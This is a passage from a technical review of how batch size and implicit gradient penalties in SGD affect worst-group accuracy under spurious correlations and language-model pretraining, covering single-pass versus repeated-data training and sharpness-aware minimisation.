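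Although y is always right, using z lowers the training loss. With ρ = 5% and w_y held fixed, the best w_z cuts the loss by 56%, because it makes the classifier more confident on the other 95% of examples. The variance penalty counteracts this. Batches differ in how many exceptions they contain, so the penalty is

$$\frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{b}\,\lVert\nabla\ell_{\text{exception}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{typical}}\rVert^2$$

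for batches of b independently drawn examples. In this model the squared difference equals

$$4e^{-2w_y}\left[\sinh^2(Bw_z)+B^2\cosh^2(Bw_z)\right],$$

which is smallest when w_z is zero and falls as w_y grows. The penalty therefore pushes the classifier away from the misleading feature and towards the reliable one.

Mirzaie and colleagues proved that the full-gradient penalty alone instead raises w_z if ρ is below one third and both B and the training set are large enough. Adding the variance penalty reverses this when B is large or the batch is small. These theorems compare the minima of two modified losses, not the paths of two algorithms. If they explain the effect, it should not be unique to SGD, because full-batch training with the variance penalty added to its loss would have the same minimum.

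The experiments used images and text. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) with ρ = 5%, using the best of six learning rates for each batch size. Coloured MNIST has digits in misleading colours, Waterbirds has birds on misleading backgrounds, and CelebA has photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Dataset | Batches of 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 67.5 | 68.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
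| Domino | 59.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| Waterbirds | 79.7 | 77.7 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| CelebA | 46.0 | 51.9 | 45.3 | 40.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 76.3 | 77.9 |

The best result always came from batches of 8 or 16. The trend is clear on Domino and Waterbirds and weak on CelebA, where batches of 8 did only one point better than batches of 256. Choosing the learning rate by worst-group accuracy probably inflates all the figures somewhat. None of these batches is close in size to the full training set, so the table doesn't test the claim about full-batch descent.

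The summary mentions no run with an explicit penalty. It does report that, on all five datasets, a measured version of the implicit penalty was lower in networks with higher worst-group accuracy. This is a correlation, and a higher learning rate or a smaller batch could have changed both the penalty and the accuracy.

Other work supports the role of the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high learning rates compared well with other regularisation methods across several datasets with misleading features. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that small-batch SGD still favours the shortcut in another simple model. The two findings are compatible if small batches weaken SGD's preference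 for the shortcut without removing it.

### Equal averages, different solutions

*The Silent Helper*, an earlier abstract on the same question, reports that the gain in worst-group accuracy does not come only from better overall generalisation. The clearest figures for this come from Mirzaie and colleagues' experiments with CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. With the learning rate fixed, increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 raised average accuracy slightly, from 91.76% to 92.02%, but lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.72% to 53.70%.

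On Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, increasing the batch size from 8 to 256 lowered both average accuracy, by 2.84 points, and worst-group accuracy, by 1.58 points. This looks more like generally poorer training. Fixing the learning rate may have put large batches at a disadvantage in both experiments.

Even so, two methods can have the same average accuracy but find different kinds of solution. Suppose 5% of test examples break a misleading pattern. A network that gets 98% of the typical examples and 50% of the exceptions right has an average accuracy of 95.6%, and so does one that gets 96% and 88% right. The share of the gap recovered compares only averages, so it would be the same for both networks.

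Geiping and colleagues and Novack and colleagues judged their large-batch experiments with explicit penalties mainly by average accuracy. Repeating the experiments on Waterbirds would be a stricter test. If the simple model's results carry over, penalising mini-batch gradients should raise worst-group accuracy in large-batch training, and penalising only the full gradient should lower it.

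## Language models and training that sees each example once

The image classifiers in the penalty experiments were trained on the same photographs hundreds or thousands of times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. In a single pass, models trained with small batches often learn more from each example, but experiments have found no regularisation advantage that a penalty would need to replace. The gap between small and large batches returns when language models are trained repeatedly on limited text. No one seems to have published an attempt to close that gap with a gradient-norm penalty.

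### Fresh examples

When training repeats a dataset, a network can lower its training loss by memorising quirks of particular examples, which doesn't help on new data. In a single pass, every batch is new, so the batch's loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. Faster optimisation therefore also improves predictions on new data. Small batches could still help, because their noise might lead training to a better solution.

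The theory gives little reason to expect small batches to regularise more than large ones when training sees each example once. Smith and colleagues' penalty is relative to the average loss on the examples in one epoch. In a single pass, each batch is an independent draw, as in Beneventano's analysis of sampling with replacement, so the average path has no variance penalty relative to L, the expected loss on new data. The only remaining penalty at this order is (η/4)‖∇L‖², which is the same for every batch size at a given learning rate.

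Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared single-pass and repeated training on three networks. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Network | Single pass | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 images |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, ten passes with random flips and crops | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2-small, 124 million parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens |

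The ImageNet runs only imitate a single pass, since they reuse each photograph in altered form.

Vyas and colleagues compared losses after equal numbers of steps. On repeated data, large batches had lower loss than small batches at first but levelled off at a higher loss. In a single pass over the data, larger batches consistently had lower loss.

Comparing runs after the same number of steps favours large batches, because a batch of 512 contains eight times as much data as a batch of 64. Vyas and colleagues chose this comparison to separate the effect of noise from the amount of computation. When they plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples, larger batches did worse. The comparison by steps therefore rules out a small-batch advantage big enough to outweigh the extra data, but it could hide a smaller one.

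Regularisation can still help when the data are fresh. A little weight decay lowered the test loss in single-pass training on CIFAR-5m, and a gradient-norm penalty might also help. Any benefit from the penalty would be separate, because small batches showed no regularising effect for it to replace.

### Noisy steps along one path

A better test changes the batch size partway through training. Vyas and colleagues distinguish a "fork in the road", where noise sends training towards a different kind of solution, from a "golden path", where SGD follows roughly the route of noiseless descent and noise only slows it down and adds random deviations. If the golden-path hypothesis is correct, removing the noise should quickly bring SGD back to that route.

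One GPT-2-small training run used batches of 64 for the first 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 at the same learning rate. The loss dropped sharply at the switch and then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, but with a delay. Switching from 512 to 64 made the loss jump and then follow the small-batch curve.

Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities. They measured the distance between two predictions as half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.2 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Shortly after the switch, the distance between the former small-batch model and a large-batch model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different random starts. Without the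 switch, the small-batch model was further from the large-batch model. On CIFAR-5m, the result also held when all the runs started from the same parameters.

This is good evidence that small batches did not produce a very different predictor. But the distance is an average over test examples, so it could be small even if the predictors differ on rare examples, such as those where a misleading pattern fails. Vyas and colleagues also do not claim that the parameters themselves stay close to a single path.

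The proof of a version of the golden-path idea assumes a quadratic loss and random noise of a fixed size. Under these assumptions, as in least-squares regression, the noise adds error without changing the average path. The proof therefore leaves out the drift towards flatter regions that noise can cause in diagonal linear networks, so the experiments are better evidence about real networks.

*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) describes a similar rapid recovery after a switch to large batches, both in a theoretical model of SGD and in realistic language-model pretraining. On hard tasks, the theory favours small batches for most of training and large ones only near the end. Small batches allow more updates from the same amount of data, and the late switch removes the remaining noise.

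### Batch size and the speed of learning

Small batches can do very well when the amount of text is fixed. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned four optimisers at each batch size, and all four did best with the smallest batches. A batch size of one allows about 1.2 million steps on this text, while a batch size of 4,096 allows only 286.

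Earlier studies had found that very small batches did badly with Adam. Marek and colleagues attribute this to the setting β₂, which controls how quickly Adam's running average of squared gradients forgets old values. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight halves in about 14 steps. That covers about 7,000 sequences with batches of 512, but only 14 with batches of one. To keep the same memory in tokens when the batch size changes from B to B*, they set

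$$\beta_2^*=\beta_2^{B^*/B}.$$

This turns 0.95 at batch size 512 into about 0.9999 at batch size one. In a repeat of an earlier experiment, the adjustment made batches of 16 and 32 perform as well as batches of 128 and 256.

On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD at batch size one matched AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at batch size 512, and Adam at batch size one beat that AdamW baseline. But Marek and colleagues ran the baseline with standard settings and did not tune it. On a model with 124 million parameters, where they tuned every optimiser's learning rate, Adam at batch size one only matched AdamW, and SGD did slightly worse.

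Their explanation concerns optimisation. Large batches allow fewer steps, so each step has to be longer, and the gradient has to predict the loss further from the current parameters. They also suggest that language models usually stop training far from convergence, where the gradient is still large compared with its noise and averaging over many examples adds little.

If small batches mainly speed up learning, switching to larger ones later in training should do no harm. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that increasing the batch size during pretraining gave a final loss 0.0053 lower than constant small batches, with 43% fewer steps. Constant large batches gave the worst final loss.

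The optimiser also affects how well large batches do. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD and Adam on text, images, genomes and molecules. With the number of examples fixed, the advantage generally moved from SGD to Adam as the batch size grew. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely. Adam was already ahead at batch size one on one genome task, while SGD was still ahead at 65,536 with a ResNet-50 on images. The paper mainly measured training loss, but validation results for its text and image transformers showed the same trend.

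They also compared the optimisers at a batch size of 1,024 in repeated and single-pass training. On 10 million tokens repeated 80 times, both optimisers brought the training loss close to zero. In a single pass through a billion tokens, SGD stayed behind. A slow method can catch up when it sees the same text many times, but a single pass may end before it does. Poor results with large batches in a single pass can therefore come entirely from slow learning.

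Batch size may still affect the kind of solution that Adam finds. Cattaneo and Shigida calculated that, without batch noise, Adam's memory adds a gradient penalty with a coefficient proportional to

$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2},$$

where β₁ controls the memory of the average gradient. The penalty applies to the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the expression is −10, so this term favours *larger* gradients, unlike Barrett and Dherin's penalty. Batch noise adds terms that can offset it.

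Cattaneo and Shigida tested the prediction by training a 280-million-parameter model on a single pass through 25 billion tokens. As they expected, raising β₂ had opposite effects at a small and a large batch size on sharpness, gradient size and validation loss. This suggests that an implicit bias can matter even in a single pass. But Marek and colleagues also recommend a higher β₂ for small batches, and their explanation is simpler: the running average needs enough tokens. The experiment therefore does not show that smaller gradients caused the improvement in validation loss.

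### Repeated passes over limited text

New text may become scarce as language models grow, which would make training repeatedly on the same text more common. Min trained models on the same one billion tokens repeatedly and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. With 1.5 billion parameters, the best validation loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. The large-batch model therefore assigned about 14% less probability to the correct next token, as a geometric mean. Two smaller models had loss gaps of 0.043 and 0.084.

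Later in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a lower training loss with batches of 512 than with batches of 64, but its validation loss was higher and eventually rose, so slow learning cannot explain the gap. Batches of 16 also reached a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher validation loss. Min attributes the advantage of batches of 64 over larger ones to gradient noise, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of an implicit gradient-norm penalty.

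Min also varied how the same text was presented to the model in each pass. The setup in the last row of the table also shares the model's *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) between input and output and applies weight decay to them.

| Training recipe | Batches of 64 | Batches of 512 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches in the same order | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Sequences reshuffled | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
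| Documents repacked into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| Repacking and embedding changes | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

The full recipe recovers 64% of the large-batch run's shortfall relative to the reshuffled small-batch run. But the recipe also improves small-batch training, so when both runs use it, the gap shrinks by only 43%.

Larger batches did relatively better when there was more distinct text, as one would expect if small batches mainly limit overfitting. This also fits Vyas and colleagues' single-pass experiments, in which small batches had no regularisation advantage.

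Min had less success imitating small-batch noise. Structured gradient noise, which had worked on images for Wu and colleagues, caused repeated gradient spikes. DiLoCo, in which several workers trained separately for 32 steps before combining their changes, did not consistently lower validation loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, by about 1.7 to 3.1 points.

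A different explicit regulariser also helps with repeated text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second next-token loss computed with some input tokens hidden at random. They estimate the gain was equivalent to about 1.3 times as much distinct text. Min notes that they used the same batch size throughout, so their results do not show whether the method would narrow the gap between batch sizes.

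### Gradient penalties in language models

The closest test of a gradient-norm penalty in language-model pretraining uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which approximately penalises the gradient norm. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained models for 10,000 steps in a single pass through C4. The table gives the validation loss.

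| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Modified SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.53 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.05 |

Ordinary SAM brought no improvement at any model size. At 1.2 billion parameters, it failed numerically until Singh and colleagues gradually increased the length of its uphill step.

They explain the failure using the earlier expression for the gradient of one example, Jᵢvᵢ. The Jacobian Jᵢ describes how the outputs respond to the parameters, and vᵢ describes how the loss responds to the outputs. SAM reduced sharpness mainly through vᵢ in their language models, but more evenly through both factors in image models. A network can reduce sharpness through vᵢ by becoming overconfident. For a choice between two tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to their score difference is p(1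 − p), where p is the probability of one token. This curvature falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, even if the confident prediction is wrong.

The modified version applies the uphill move to Jᵢ but keeps vᵢ at its original value. It also scales the move the way Adam scales its steps. Novack and colleagues' Jacobian penalties had mostly failed on images, but they discarded vᵢ.

The results also suggest that sharpness alone does not explain good predictions. In a shorter run of the smallest model in the table, sharpness was 10.6 with AdamW, 6.2 with modified SAM and 2.7 with ordinary SAM, yet ordinary SAM had the highest validation loss.

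All these runs used batches of 256, so they cannot show whether a gradient penalty would help large-batch training match small-batch training. The comparisons also used equal numbers of steps, although both versions of SAM need about twice as much computation per step as AdamW.

SAM has done better in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) reports gains at every model size tested. Singh and colleagues point out that parameters move less during fine-tuning than during pretraining. Fine-tuning also often repeats a small dataset, so SAM may have more overfitting to prevent.
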